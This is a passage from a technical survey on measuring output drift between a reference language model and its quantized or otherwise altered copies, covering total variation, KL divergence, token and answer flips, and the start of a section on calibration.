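Drift comes close to these limits only when about half the probability is on tokens whose logits rose the most and half on tokens whose logits fell the most. The example nearly meets this condition because "yes" and "no" have the two extreme changes and share over 90% of the probability. Real language models rarely meet it. The limits held in all 7,000 of Wu and Xu's comparisons, but the mean TV was only about 7% of the mean limit computed from the largest logit change. With such a large vocabulary, the largest change is usually on a token the model would almost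 never produce.

Suppose we add one such token, "zebra", to the example, with a logit of −10 in the reference and −8 in the variant. The span rises from 0.5 to 2.3, and the limit on TV rises from 0.125 to 0.575. The actual TV is still 0.117, because "zebra" has a probability of less than 0.003% in both models. A small span therefore guarantees small drift, but drift can also be small when the span is large. Wu and Xu recommend setting limits on TV and KL directly.

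### From one token to a whole test set

To measure drift over a set of texts, an evaluator runs both models with teacher forcing, computes TV and KL at every position, and records each value with its token, text and slice. The method works for any model that predicts a sequence. In *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*, Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that generate proteins, scoring natural sequences of 100 to 300 amino acids. Proteins generated by the 4-bit models were largely similar to those from the original models in predicted structure and other properties, but the per-token KL revealed shifts in the probabilities that varied from model to model. The researchers also recorded the full-precision model's uncertainty at each position, which helps show whether drift is concentrated where that model had no strong preference.

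An evaluator then has to summarise thousands of values, and no single statistic is enough. If 995 of 1,000 tokens have a KL of 0.001 and the other five have a KL of 1.0, the mean is 0.006, the same as for a variant with a KL of 0.006 at every token. The median and the 99th percentile are both 0.001, so neither reflects the five outliers. The maximum shows that at least one exists, but it depends on one token and tends to rise as the test set grows.

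Real comparisons show this skew. In Wu and Xu's test of BF16 with eager attention, the total variation distance had a mean of 0.07, a 95th percentile of 0.26 and a maximum of 0.93, so on one prompt nearly all the probability moved to other tokens. Athmaram and colleagues found that a 3-bit model's first choice differed from the original's on a small share of tokens, but those tokens accounted for most of the divergence.

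The choice of statistic can even decide which variant looks better. An example in the documentation of *mlx kld*, a tool for comparing models in Apple's MLX software, compares two 5-bit copies of Qwen3.5-27B:

| KL statistic | "oQ5" copy | "5bit" copy |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0021 | 0.0023 |
| Mean | 0.0093 | 0.0105 |
| 99th percentile | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Maximum | 2.03 | 4.07 |

The "oQ5" copy has the lower median, mean and maximum, but the "5bit" copy has the lower 99th percentile. Each copy's mean is more than four times its median, so a minority of tokens probably contributes most of the total.

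### The statistics in llama.cpp

The program llama.cpp includes a tool that automates this comparison. As llama.cpp's *Perplexity* explains, the user first runs the 16-bit model on a text and saves its logits, then runs the quantized model on the same text. Besides KL and the change in perplexity, the tool calculates how much the probability of the correct next token changed (mean, root mean square and percentiles), how strongly those probabilities correlate between the models, and how often both models rank the same token first. The table gives some of the published results for Llama 3 8B on the WikiText-2 test set. The changes in probability are in percentage points, and a positive change means the quantized model predicted the text better.

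| Version | Size (GiB) | Mean KL | Mean change | 1st percentile | 99th percentile | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (q8_0) | 7.96 | 0.0014 | −0.02 | −3.7 | +3.5 | 97.7% |
| 6-bit (q6_K) | 6.14 | 0.0055 | −0.01 | −6.8 | +6.4 | 96.0% |
| 4-bit (q4_K_M) | 4.58 | 0.031 | −0.60 | −19.6 | +12.1 | 91.9% |
| 2-bit (q2_K) | 2.96 | 0.445 | −9.12 | −87.2 | +25.9 | 71.1% |

The percentiles help separate noise from damage. If quantization only added noise, the correct token's probability would rise about as often as it fell, and by about as much. This is nearly true at 8 and 6 bits. At 4 bits the losses are clearly larger than the gains, and at 2 bits the worst 1% of tokens lost at least 87 percentage points. Dutta and colleagues suggested comparing the changes to symmetric noise, which fits this model well under mild compression but badly under heavy compression.

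Athmaram and colleagues found another way that compression differs from adding random noise. Their 3-bit copy of Qwen3-4B had more spread-out probabilities than the original, so sampling it at a temperature of 0.6 gave the same average uncertainty as sampling the original at 0.74. Adding random noise of the same size to the original's logits did not have this effect. TV and KL measure how far the distribution moved, but not whether it became flatter or sharper. Recording the entropy of each distribution, which measures how spread out it is, provides that information.

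The tool saves the reference logits in a 16-bit format, which adds error. Comparing the unquantized Llama 3 model with its own saved logits gave a mean KL of 0.00055, about 40% of the figure for the 8-bit copy. The size of this error depends on the setup. In another build, running on a CPU, even the KL between BF16 and FP16 copies was only 0.000025. Comparing the reference model with its own saved logits gives the right baseline for a particular build.

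The error bars are probably too narrow as well. They are calculated as if KL values followed a bell curve, but the values are heavily skewed, and neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Resampling whole texts would give a more realistic range. Older versions of the tool also print the 99th percentile of KL twice. One of the two lines should have been the 90th, according to the note accompanying llama.cpp's *fix KLD percentile output*.

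### Keeping only the most likely tokens

Saving every logit takes a lot of space. The llama.cpp file for the WikiText-2 test set is 11 GiB for Llama 2 and 37 GiB for Llama 3, which has a larger vocabulary. Evaluators may therefore keep only the $k$ most likely tokens at each position, and some hosted models return only those.

One way to handle the missing tokens is to rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, but this can raise or lower the result. In the example, keeping "yes" and "no" and rescaling raises TV from 0.117 to 0.124, while keeping only "yes" lowers it to zero. *logprobe 0.4.0*, a tool for checking log-probabilities, comes with a similar warning that rescaling can give an entropy above or below the true value.

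Putting all the other tokens into a single "everything else" category is safer. Qamar and colleagues prove that merging tokens can never increase TV or JS, so the result is a lower limit on the true drift. The size of the underestimate depends on which tokens are merged. In the example, merging "no" and "perhaps" leaves TV at 0.117 because both gained probability, while merging "yes" and "no" reduces it to 0.005 because the gain in "no" offsets most of the loss in "yes".

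The true TV exceeds the merged TV by at most the smaller of the two models' probabilities for the "everything else" category. If the saved tokens cover 99% of the reference's probability, the merged TV is at most 0.01 too low. Computing the merged TV requires the variant's probabilities for the tokens the reference ranked highest, since the two models' top-$k$ lists may differ. KL has no comparable upper limit, because one unsaved token with an extremely small probability in the variant could add a large amount.

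KL can also be estimated without a list of top tokens. Wu and Xu point out that if the variant samples tokens and both models score them, the average of $w \ln w$ equals the KL from reference to variant, where $w$ is the reference's probability for a token divided by the variant's. The average takes many samples to settle.

### When rounding errors swamp the KL

KL can never be negative, yet llama.cpp's comparison of BF16 and FP16 copies of Llama 3 8B lists negative values for at least 10% of tokens. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trace negative values in PyTorch to rounding. PyTorch users have reported such values since 2019. The usual advice has been to replace them with zero, but that leaves many positive values that are equally wrong.

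The problem arises because KL is a small remainder after much larger terms cancel. In the three-token example, 0.131 − 0.098 − 0.005 leaves 0.029, which is large enough that rounding error doesn't matter. If the logit differences were 1,000 times smaller, the terms would also shrink about 1,000 times, to around $10^{-4}$, but the KL would be a million times smaller, at $2.8 \times 10^{-8}$. In FP32, the rounding error in a single log-probability can be that large.

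Yang and colleagues tested PyTorch's KL formulas for standard families of distributions against exact answers. In FP32, over 85% of results were off by at least 1% when the true KL was near $10^{-7}$. In FP16, the same was true near $10^{-3}$, which is about the mean KL of the 8-bit Llama model above. KL is therefore hardest to compute for the most accurate quantized copies and the null variants.

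To see whether this affects real decisions, they quantized Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in several ways and computed its KL from the original on 16,384 tokens of WikiText-2, running the models in FP16. They also quantized each of the model's 28 layers to 8 bits on its own and ranked the layers by the resulting KL. Developers use such rankings to choose which layers to keep at higher precision. The table compares three ways of computing KL against a 64-bit calculation. The first two columns of figures are for 8-bit copies of the whole model, one made with GPTQ, which uses calibration data, and the other by plain rounding to the nearest value.

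| How KL was computed | Error in mean KL, GPTQ | Error in mean KL, plain rounding | Layer pairs in the wrong order (of 378) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's `F.kl_div` | −19.0% | −4.4% | 19 |
| Repaired `F.kl_div`, same inputs | +16.5% | +4.4% | 20 |
| Directly from the logits | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |

With the standard function, 30.2% of the GPTQ copy's tokens had a negative KL, and 24 of the 28 layers had a negative average. Another PyTorch function returned infinity for almost every token because about 38% of the probabilities were too small for FP16 and were rounded to zero.

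The middle row separates two sources of error. *Operator error* comes from the arithmetic inside the KL function, and the repaired function eliminates it. *Input rounding error* is already in the probabilities passed to the function, because softmax has rounded them to 16 bits. The rounded probabilities no longer add up to exactly one, so even perfect arithmetic can give a negative result. Converting them to a more precise format at this point can't restore the lost digits.

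The remedy is to start from the logits. Yang and colleagues take the differences between the two models' logits, and from these calculate $w_i = \ln(p_i/q_i)$ for each token without first rounding the two probabilities separately. They then use an equivalent formula for KL:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_i q_i\left(w_i e^{w_i} - e^{w_i} + 1\right)$$

The extra terms, $-e^{w_i} + 1$, add up to zero when weighted by $q_i$, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. But they make every term in the sum zero or positive, so nothing large has to cancel. For the three-token example, the terms are 0.0144, 0.0141 and 0.0002. The calculation uses 64-bit arithmetic and special routines that stay accurate when $w_i$ is near zero. It can't recover detail the model lost by rounding the logits, which is another reason to compute the output layer in FP32.

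The practical harm in the layer test was modest. PyTorch's most common configuration still selected the right layers to protect. Several others selected one wrong layer out of eight, and the worst, in BF16, selected four wrong ones, which raised the resulting model's true KL by 9.8%. The effect on null measurements was much larger. When Yang and colleagues compared runs of the same unquantized model with and without cached intermediate results, `F.kl_div` was off by more than 600% in both FP32 and FP16. An evaluator who used it to compute the noise baseline could get a meaningless number.

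### How large is a large KL?

The same compression format moves some models much further than others. Llama.cpp's 4-bit format gave a mean KL of 0.013 for Llama 2 7B and 0.031 for Llama 3 8B, and its 2-bit format gave 0.109 and 0.445. Qamar and colleagues found even wider gaps in TV between models of similar size. They compared the probabilities for the first token after each of 1,530 multiple-choice questions:

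| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit, mixed precision | 4-bit, uniform | 2-bit, mixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.057 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.021 | 0.055 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| Teuken-7B | 0.048 | 0.143 | 0.541 | 0.585 |

Within each model, TV clearly separates two 4-bit formats of nearly the same size. The mixed-precision format keeps sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, it had a quarter of the uniform format's TV, although their accuracy was almost identical (32.2% and 32.1%). TV is harder to compare between models, since 8-bit rounding of Teuken-7B and 2-bit rounding of Mistral-7B both produce a TV of about 0.05. The test also covers only one position per question, in models without chat training, so these values may not carry over to whole replies.

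Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, tried to give KL a common scale by measuring many kinds of change in the same way. They calculated the log-probability that each model gave to each of 10,000 whole texts. For any two models, half the variance of the difference between these log-probabilities approximates the KL. They divided it by the average length of a text to get bits per byte:

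| Models compared | Median KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Same model, 1,000 training steps apart, late in training | 0.011 |
| Same design trained from different random seeds | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 |
| Two models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two models chosen at random | 2.2 |

Kishino and colleagues' figures of 0.44 and 0.49 bits per byte are hard to reconcile with the per-token results. Taken at face value, they mean that quantizing a model to 8 bits changes it about as much as fine-tuning does. If a token is about four bytes long, llama.cpp's figures for Llama 3 8B are roughly 0.0005 bits per byte at 8 bits and 0.011 at 4 bits. These are far smaller, and they differ by a factor of 23, whereas Kishino and colleagues' two figures are almost equal.

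The models, texts and quantization methods differ, but the method of estimating KL probably matters too. Small errors in the same direction add up over a whole text, and squaring the total magnifies them. Kishino and colleagues also found that 8-bit quantization shifted models of the same type in nearly the same direction, which they interpret as a sign that quantization causes a structured change. The near-equal results at 8 and 4 bits suggest that part of the shift may instead have come from something both sets of runs shared, such as the software or the number format.

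Their scale is useful for comparing results obtained with their method, but it doesn't apply to a per-token KL from llama.cpp. An evaluator can build a small scale for a particular model by measuring a few familiar changes with the same text, temperature and code: a null variant, an 8-bit copy, and perhaps the model's previous release if it uses the same vocabulary. A KL of 0.03 is easier to judge when the null variant scores 0.0005 and the last routine update scored 0.2.

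## Counting changed decisions

With greedy decoding, a user sees drift only when the most likely token changes, and someone who reads only the final answer sees it only when that answer changes. Researchers count both kinds of change and often call both "flips".

### What each measure counts

A *token flip* is a position at which the two models' most likely tokens differ. Evaluators count token flips under teacher forcing. The llama.cpp tool prints the share of positions where the top token is the same. For 4-bit Llama 3 8B that share is 91.9%, so the token flip rate is 8.1%. Even very mild compression flips some tokens. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a copy of Qwen3-8B at 5.7 bits per weight as lossless in distribution, but the copy still flipped tokens, at under 4% of positions.

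Wu and Xu define *top-k overlap* as the share of one model's $k$ most likely tokens that also appear in the other model's top $k$. It ignores order, so in the earlier example, where "yes" and "no" swap places, the top-2 overlap is 100% even though the top token changes. It can also fall when two improbable tokens swap places across the cutoff at the bottom of the list, which no user would notice.

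Questions with a correct answer allow further measures. An *answer flip* is a question whose answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Churn also includes questions where one wrong answer replaces another. *Correctness agreement* is the share of questions that both models answer correctly. Suppose a reference and a variant answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
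|---|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 560 | 40 | 600 |
| Reference wrong | 35 | 365 | 400 |
| Total | 595 | 405 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 60.0% to 59.5%. Answer flips total 40 + 35 = 75, or 7.5%, and correctness agreement is 56.0%. The table doesn't give the exact churn, because the models may have given different wrong answers to some of the 365 questions they both got wrong. If they did so on 25 of them, churn is 10%.

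An evaluator who has only the two accuracies and the correctness agreement $C$ can still recover the answer flips:

$$\text{answer flips} = A_{\text{ref}} + A_{\text{var}} - 2C = 0.600 + 0.595 - 2(0.560) = 0.075$$

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, proposed correctness agreement as a measure for quantized models and showed that accuracy constrains it very little. Two models with accuracies of 60.0% and 59.5% could have a correctness agreement anywhere from 19.5% to 59.5%. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. The two models above are both right or both wrong on 92.5% of questions, compared with an expected 51.9% for two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, which here is (92.5 − 51.9) / (100 − 51.9), or 0.84.

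Correctness agreement, the share of questions that both models answer correctly, is easy to misread because it depends on the reference model's accuracy. A perfect copy of a model with 60% accuracy scores only 60%. Rababah and colleagues interpret an agreement of 68.2% as a flip rate of 31.8%, but this counts every question that both models got wrong as a flip. Subtracting twice the agreement from the sum of the two models' accuracies, 80.8% and 71.0%, gives a flip rate of 15.4%. Even that may overstate the effect of quantization. The perplexity of their Llama-3.2-3B rose from 8.16 in the original to 10.23 in the 8-bit copy, but only to 10.24 in the 6-bit copy, so they probably ran the original differently from the copies.

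### When the top token can change

Whether a token flips depends on how far the logits move and on the reference's margin, the gap between its two highest logits. Wu and Xu prove that the top token can't change while the span of the logit difference is smaller than the margin.

Call the reference's top token $a$, any other token $b$, the margin $\gamma$ and the span $s$. In the reference, $a$ leads $b$ by at least $\gamma$. In the variant, the lead is

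$$(z_a + \varepsilon_a) - (z_b + \varepsilon_b) = (z_a - z_b) - (\varepsilon_b - \varepsilon_a) \ge \gamma - s,$$

because no two entries of $\varepsilon$ differ by more than $s$. If $s < \gamma$, the lead is still positive for every $b$, so $a$ stays on top.

In the three-token example, the span of 0.5 exceeds the margin of 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4, so the rule allows a flip. One occurs, because "no" ends at 1.8 and "yes" at 1.7. But a span larger than the margin doesn't always cause a flip. If "yes" had risen by 0.3 and "no" had fallen by 0.2, the span would still be 0.5, but the lead of "yes" would have grown to 0.9. According to Du and colleagues, a flip happens exactly when some token gains more on the leader than the gap that separated them. In the original example, "no" gained 0.5 on "yes", which was only 0.4 ahead.

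The rule is conservative in practice, because the span usually depends on tokens that were never close to the top. In Wu and Xu's test with 8-bit weights, the largest logit change averaged 0.97, so the span could have been nearly 2. Yet the top token changed on none of the 376 prompts with a margin of at least 1, on 4.8% of those with margins between 0.5 and 1, and on 17.4% of those between 0.25 and 0.5. Eager attention in BF16, which was noisier, changed the top token on 2.7% of prompts with margins of at least 1.

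The margin can matter more than the size of the error. Du and colleagues compared TinyLlama's BF16 and FP16 outputs and found that errors in the earlier layers were about as large on prompts whose outputs stayed the same as on those whose outputs diverged. The median margin, however, was about 5.9 where the outputs agreed and 0.00001 at the point where they diverged.

### Similar accuracy, different answers

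Dutta and colleagues introduced answer flips as a measure for compressed language models. They tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks and found up to 13.6% flips at nearly unchanged accuracy. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights had a negligible number of flips. When they removed layers, flips rose almost in proportion to the number removed, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, hardly changed.

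Harder tests produced more flips. The same 4-bit method flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU but only 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. Larger models flipped fewer answers, though Llama 2 70B still flipped 3% to 8% at 4 bits. Dutta and colleagues did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because two models rarely produce exactly the same wrong text when they write freely. On multiple-choice tests, including those changes would have raised their counts by about 20% to 40%.

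The highest rates of changed decisions, 12% to 30%, came from 8-bit and 4-bit models on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems. Some of these changes may be ordinary numerical noise, since Du and colleagues found that switching number formats alone flipped 19% of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's maths answers.

At first it seems odd that gains and losses should nearly cancel. A right answer has several wrong ones to change to, while a wrong answer has only one right option to land on. The explanation is that models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so their wrong answers have smaller margins and change more often. Dutta and colleagues measured this on MMLU, with margins in probabilities. The last two columns are for 4-bit copies made with the bitsandbytes library:

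| Model | Mean margin when right | Mean margin when wrong | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.715 | 0.493 | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.720 | 0.435 | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.758 | 0.434 | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi 6B | 0.720 | 0.363 | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi 34B | 0.824 | 0.469 | 6.0% | 19.4% |

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly before compression, and its answers change at the same rates as the 70B model's. Of the 600 right answers, 5.0%, or 30, become wrong. Of the 400 wrong answers, 13.2%, or about 53, change. If the new answers were picked at random from the other three options, a third of them, or about 18, would be right. The true share is usually higher, because the right answer was often a close second choice. If it is half, about 26 become right. Accuracy then falls by between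 0.4 and 1.2 points, although about 5% of answers flip between right and wrong.

This balance is common but not guaranteed. An 8-bit copy of Yi 34B made with another method, SmoothQuant, changed 36.4% of the original model's right answers and 55.2% of its wrong ones. Even if every changed wrong answer had become right, the gains could have matched the losses only if the original model's accuracy was about 60% or lower.

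### Estimating token flips from TV and KL

Many compression reports give a divergence but no flip count. Felicio studied whether readers can estimate the flip count from the divergence, using 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The copies covered nine kinds of change: simple rounding, two calibrated quantization methods, three kinds of pruning, cache quantization, layer removal and random noise in the weights. Felicio measured KL, TV and token flips for each copy at the same positions, under teacher forcing.

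The fraction of top tokens that changed, divided by mean TV, had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of copies. A mean TV of 0.03 therefore suggests that about 3% of top tokens changed, whatever the compression method.

KL needs a different conversion. If compression moves all the logits by a small amount, doubling that amount roughly doubles the shift in the margin, so about twice as many positions are close enough to flip. But KL grows with the square of the shift, so it quadruples. Flips therefore grow roughly as the square root of KL:

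$$\text{token flip rate} \approx \kappa \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

Halving KL reduces flips by only about 30%, so reporting KL alone can overstate the reduction in changed decisions. For example, Google's Gemma 3 models trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding had 29% to 57% of the KL that ordinary 4-bit rounding produced, but 55% to 77% as many flips.

Felicio found that the factor $\kappa$ was nearly the same for all nine kinds of change when the model and text were fixed, but ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. A KL of 0.03 can therefore correspond to changes in anywhere from 2% to 10% of top tokens.

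A reader who knows the type of text can estimate the flip rate from KL more accurately. On natural Wikipedia text, Felicio's median ratio of flips to $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ was 0.46. For llama.cpp's 4-bit Llama 3 8B, which had a KL of 0.031 on such text, this ratio predicts a flip rate of 8.1%, which matches the published figure. For the 8-bit copy, it predicts 1.7%, while the published figure is 2.3%.

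### Why averaging makes KL depend on the text

The factor varies mainly because KL is averaged over tokens before the square root is taken. For example, two texts can both have a mean KL of 0.01 when every token in the first has a KL of 0.01, but in the second a tenth of the tokens have a KL of 0.1 and the rest have a KL of zero.

| | Mean KL | Square root of the mean | Mean of the square roots |
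|---|---|---|---|
| Drift spread evenly | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Drift on a tenth of tokens | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.032 |

The number of flips follows the last column because each token's chance of flipping depends on its own drift. The first text would therefore have about three times as many flips, although both have the same mean KL. For real text, Felicio divided the last column by the one before it and got 0.38 for worked maths solutions, where drift is concentrated, and 0.75 for natural text. Differences in this ratio explained 70% of the variation in the conversion from KL to flips.

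Total variation (TV) can safely be averaged across tokens because it grows in proportion to the logit shift at each one. Averaging the square root of each token's KL divergence would work nearly as well, but this is rare in reports.

This affects which of two variants looks better. Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with the lower divergence had more flips:

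| Copies compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by TV |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL divergence is a safe way to rank variants within one test. Total variation distance (TV) is much more reliable for comparing reports that used different models or texts. When an evaluator can run both models, counting the changed decisions directly is better than estimating them and takes no extra work.

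### Why the ratio to TV is near one

No theorem requires the flip rate to match TV, but Felicio proves that a top token can change only if the TV at that position is at least half the probability margin between it and its replacement. The original top token can lose at most the TV and its replacement can gain at most the TV, and together these changes must close the gap. In the three-token example, the gap is 0.554 − 0.371 = 0.183, so a flip needs a TV of at least 0.092, and the actual TV is 0.117. The resulting limit on the overall flip rate is loose, since copies typically reached only 16% of it.

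A simple case shows where the ratio of one comes from. Suppose only two tokens compete at each position, and margins near zero are evenly spread, with a density of $\rho$ positions per unit of margin. Compression shifts each margin by a small amount $d$, up or down with equal chance. Half the shifts go towards the boundary, and those flip every position with a margin below $d$, so the flip rate is $\rho d/2$. The same shift moves the leader's probability by about $d\,\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)$ at a position with margin $g$, where $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ is the leader's probability. The average TV is then

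$$\rho d \int_0^\infty \sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\,dg = \frac{\rho d}{2},$$

which is the same as the flip rate.

Real text departs from this case in two ways that mostly offset each other. Small margins are more common than large ones, which raises the number of flips relative to TV. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which adds to TV without changing the decision. When Felicio added random noise to the original models' logits, the ratio was within about 4% of its value under real compression. The ratio therefore seems to depend more on how language models spread their probabilities than on the compression method. A method whose errors don't resemble random noise could give a different ratio.

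### Where the predictions failed

Felicio tested these results on new data in two rounds, writing down the predictions before generating the text. The first round used Python solutions from eight of the models already studied. The square-root relation held for all eight, and their median ratios of flips to TV were between 0.98 and 1.05. The other three predictions concerned KL, and each failed for at least half the models:

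- The factor $\kappa$, predicted from how concentrated the drift was, missed its 15% tolerance for five models.
- The conversion from KL to TV at individual tokens fell outside the expected range for four.
- No model kept every compression method within 5.5% of a shared KL curve, and the largest deviation was 43%. This test was too strict, since only 38% of the original results would have passed it.

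The second round tested three new models on four kinds of text, and included production quantization software and published quantized checkpoints. The ratio of flips to TV stayed within the expected band for 37 of the 38 published checkpoints and production runs. But on code, the median ratio across all copies of Mistral-Nemo was 0.91, below the registered minimum of 0.99, and the median for Granite 3.3 8B was slightly below it at 0.987. Only 58% of Mistral-Nemo's copies fell within the expected band on code, and 75% on natural text. Using TV to predict Mistral-Nemo's flips on one kind of text from another gave a typical error of 15.6%, above the 10% limit, though the error using KL was 51.8%.

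TV therefore gives a good estimate of token flips, but it can be off by 10% or more on a new model. Felicio also checked two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, and found ratios in the usual range. Felicio did not register those checks in advance, and larger mixture-of-experts models remain untested.

The estimate has a practical use in *speculative decoding*, where a fast draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, keeping those that match its own choices. With greedy decoding, each token flip between the two models causes a rejected token. In tests on the vLLM engine, Felicio predicted the share of accepted tokens from TV with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. Predictions from KL were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on maths and 18% to 22% on code.

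### Flips and uncertainty

The same logit shift changes the probabilities much more when the model is uncertain. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, a change of 0.5 in the gap between their logits moves about 12 percentage points of probability from one to the other. If they have probabilities of 99% and 1%, narrowing the gap by 0.5 moves less than one point.

In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model with its 3-bit copy on competition maths problems. The KL divergence at each position closely followed the original's entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.92. It was highest where the copy produced words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning, and lowest at mathematical and formatting tokens.

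The margin is a better guide to flips than entropy. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Precision on Demand*, ran a 4-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B on text generated by an 8-bit version, and 3.79% of 36,724 tokens flipped. The 15% of positions where the 4-bit version had the smallest margins included 94% of the flips, while the 15% where it had the highest entropy included 78%. The high-entropy positions accounted for slightly more of the total KL, at 59% compared with 55% for the small-margin positions.

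Two extreme cases show why entropy and margin differ. If two tokens have 50% each, the entropy is only 0.69 nats, but the margin is zero, so the slightest change can flip the decision. If one token has 30% and 70 others have 1% each, the entropy is 3.6 nats, but the top token leads by 3.4 logits and is very unlikely to be overtaken. Evaluators should therefore use low margins to find fragile decisions, and entropy to find where the distribution as a whole is likely to move.

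Drift in confident positions deserves separate attention because near ties can't explain it. In their protein models, Zeisler and colleagues treat high KL divergence at low entropy as substantial disagreement.

### From one changed token to a different answer

*Precision on Demand* reports a maths problem on which two freely generated texts diverged after "We are told that a candle". The 8-bit version then began bold text, while the 4-bit version wrote "melts". Neither choice is a mistake, but the two versions generated every later token from different preceding text.

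Most outputs can therefore change even when few tokens flip. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) compared decoding one token at a time with speculative decoding, using the same Qwen3-0.6B weights in BF16. On maths problems under teacher forcing, 0.7% of tokens flipped. In free generation of up to 128 tokens, 41% of the maths outputs differed, as did 78% of answers to multiple-choice science questions. The science answers had about twice as many positions with a margin of 0.25 or less as the maths outputs. Every first difference occurred at a near tie, with a margin of at most 0.375.

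If each of 128 tokens had an independent 0.7% chance of flipping, 59% of outputs would differ. The actual figure for maths was lower, probably because fragile positions cluster, with several in some outputs and none in others. Felicio also saw clustering. In all 43 pairs of models tested, a formula that treated disagreements as independent overestimated the share of draft tokens the main model would accept, by a little over two percentage points on average.

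Flips can also come earlier than the average rate suggests. If each token had an independent 3.79% chance of flipping, the median first flip would be at about the 18th token. When Khan and colleagues let the 4-bit version generate text freely, the median was the 2nd token. An answer can reasonably open in many ways, so the top candidates for the first few tokens often have similar probabilities. A test that averages over all positions gives these tokens little weight, although a flip there affects everything that follows.

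It also matters which words the compressed copy switches to. In the tests by Lotfi and colleagues, the ratio of the most affected words, mostly words of hesitation, to the least affected tokens rose from 0.57 in the original's reasoning to 1.15 in the 3-bit copy's. A flip rate counts a change to "Wait" the same as a change from one synonym to another, even though "Wait" can start a new line of reasoning hundreds of tokens long.

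Some outputs partly match again after they diverge. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) compares ordinary and speculative decoding in FP16, which rounds more finely than BF16. Only 6% of the 100-token outputs differed, and the first difference typically came at token 38. In two thirds of the outputs that differed, the two texts later shared a run of at least eight tokens.

For freely generated text, *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) records the position of the first mismatched token, as a count and relative to the length of the output. This shows how early the two models' outputs diverge, but not whether the difference changes the answer. Replies that differ from the second token may still reach the same answer, and a mismatch after 200 identical tokens may change the final number.

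## Checking whether confidence still matches accuracy

Software often acts on a model's *confidence*, the probability the model gives to its answer. A program might accept answers given at 80% confidence or more and send the rest to a person. Compression can change which answers pass that threshold without changing any of the answers. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that splits its probability 51% to 49% between two options before quantization and 95% to 5% afterwards.

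A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. The word has a different meaning in "calibration data", the text used to tune a quantizer, which is more clearly called "tuning text".

### Three measures of calibration

The most common measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers $n_k$ in each bin:

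$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\right|$$

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. On 600 of them, its average confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 85%. On the other 400, its average confidence is 60% and its accuracy is 50%. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that answers 1,000 questions with 70% confidence and gets 700 right has an ECE of zero. So does a model that answers 500 of them with 95% confidence, getting 475 right, and the other 500 with 45% confidence, getting 225 right. Both models are 70% accurate, but only the second model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check.

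The *Brier score* detects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.21 while the second scores 0.15. For multiple-choice questions, evaluators usually sum the squared gaps over all the options.

*Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct option. It penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. A correct option given a probability of 30% adds 1.2 to the sum, while one given 1% adds 4.6.

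### Bins and sample size

The choice of bins can bias ECE in either direction. Wide bins can make it too low because opposite errors within a bin cancel. Suppose half the answers in a bin have 61% confidence and are right 71% of the time, and the other half have 69% confidence and are right 59% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so it adds nothing to ECE.

Bins with few answers have the opposite problem. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in a bin of $n$ answers with true accuracy $a$ will differ from $a$ by chance, on average by about

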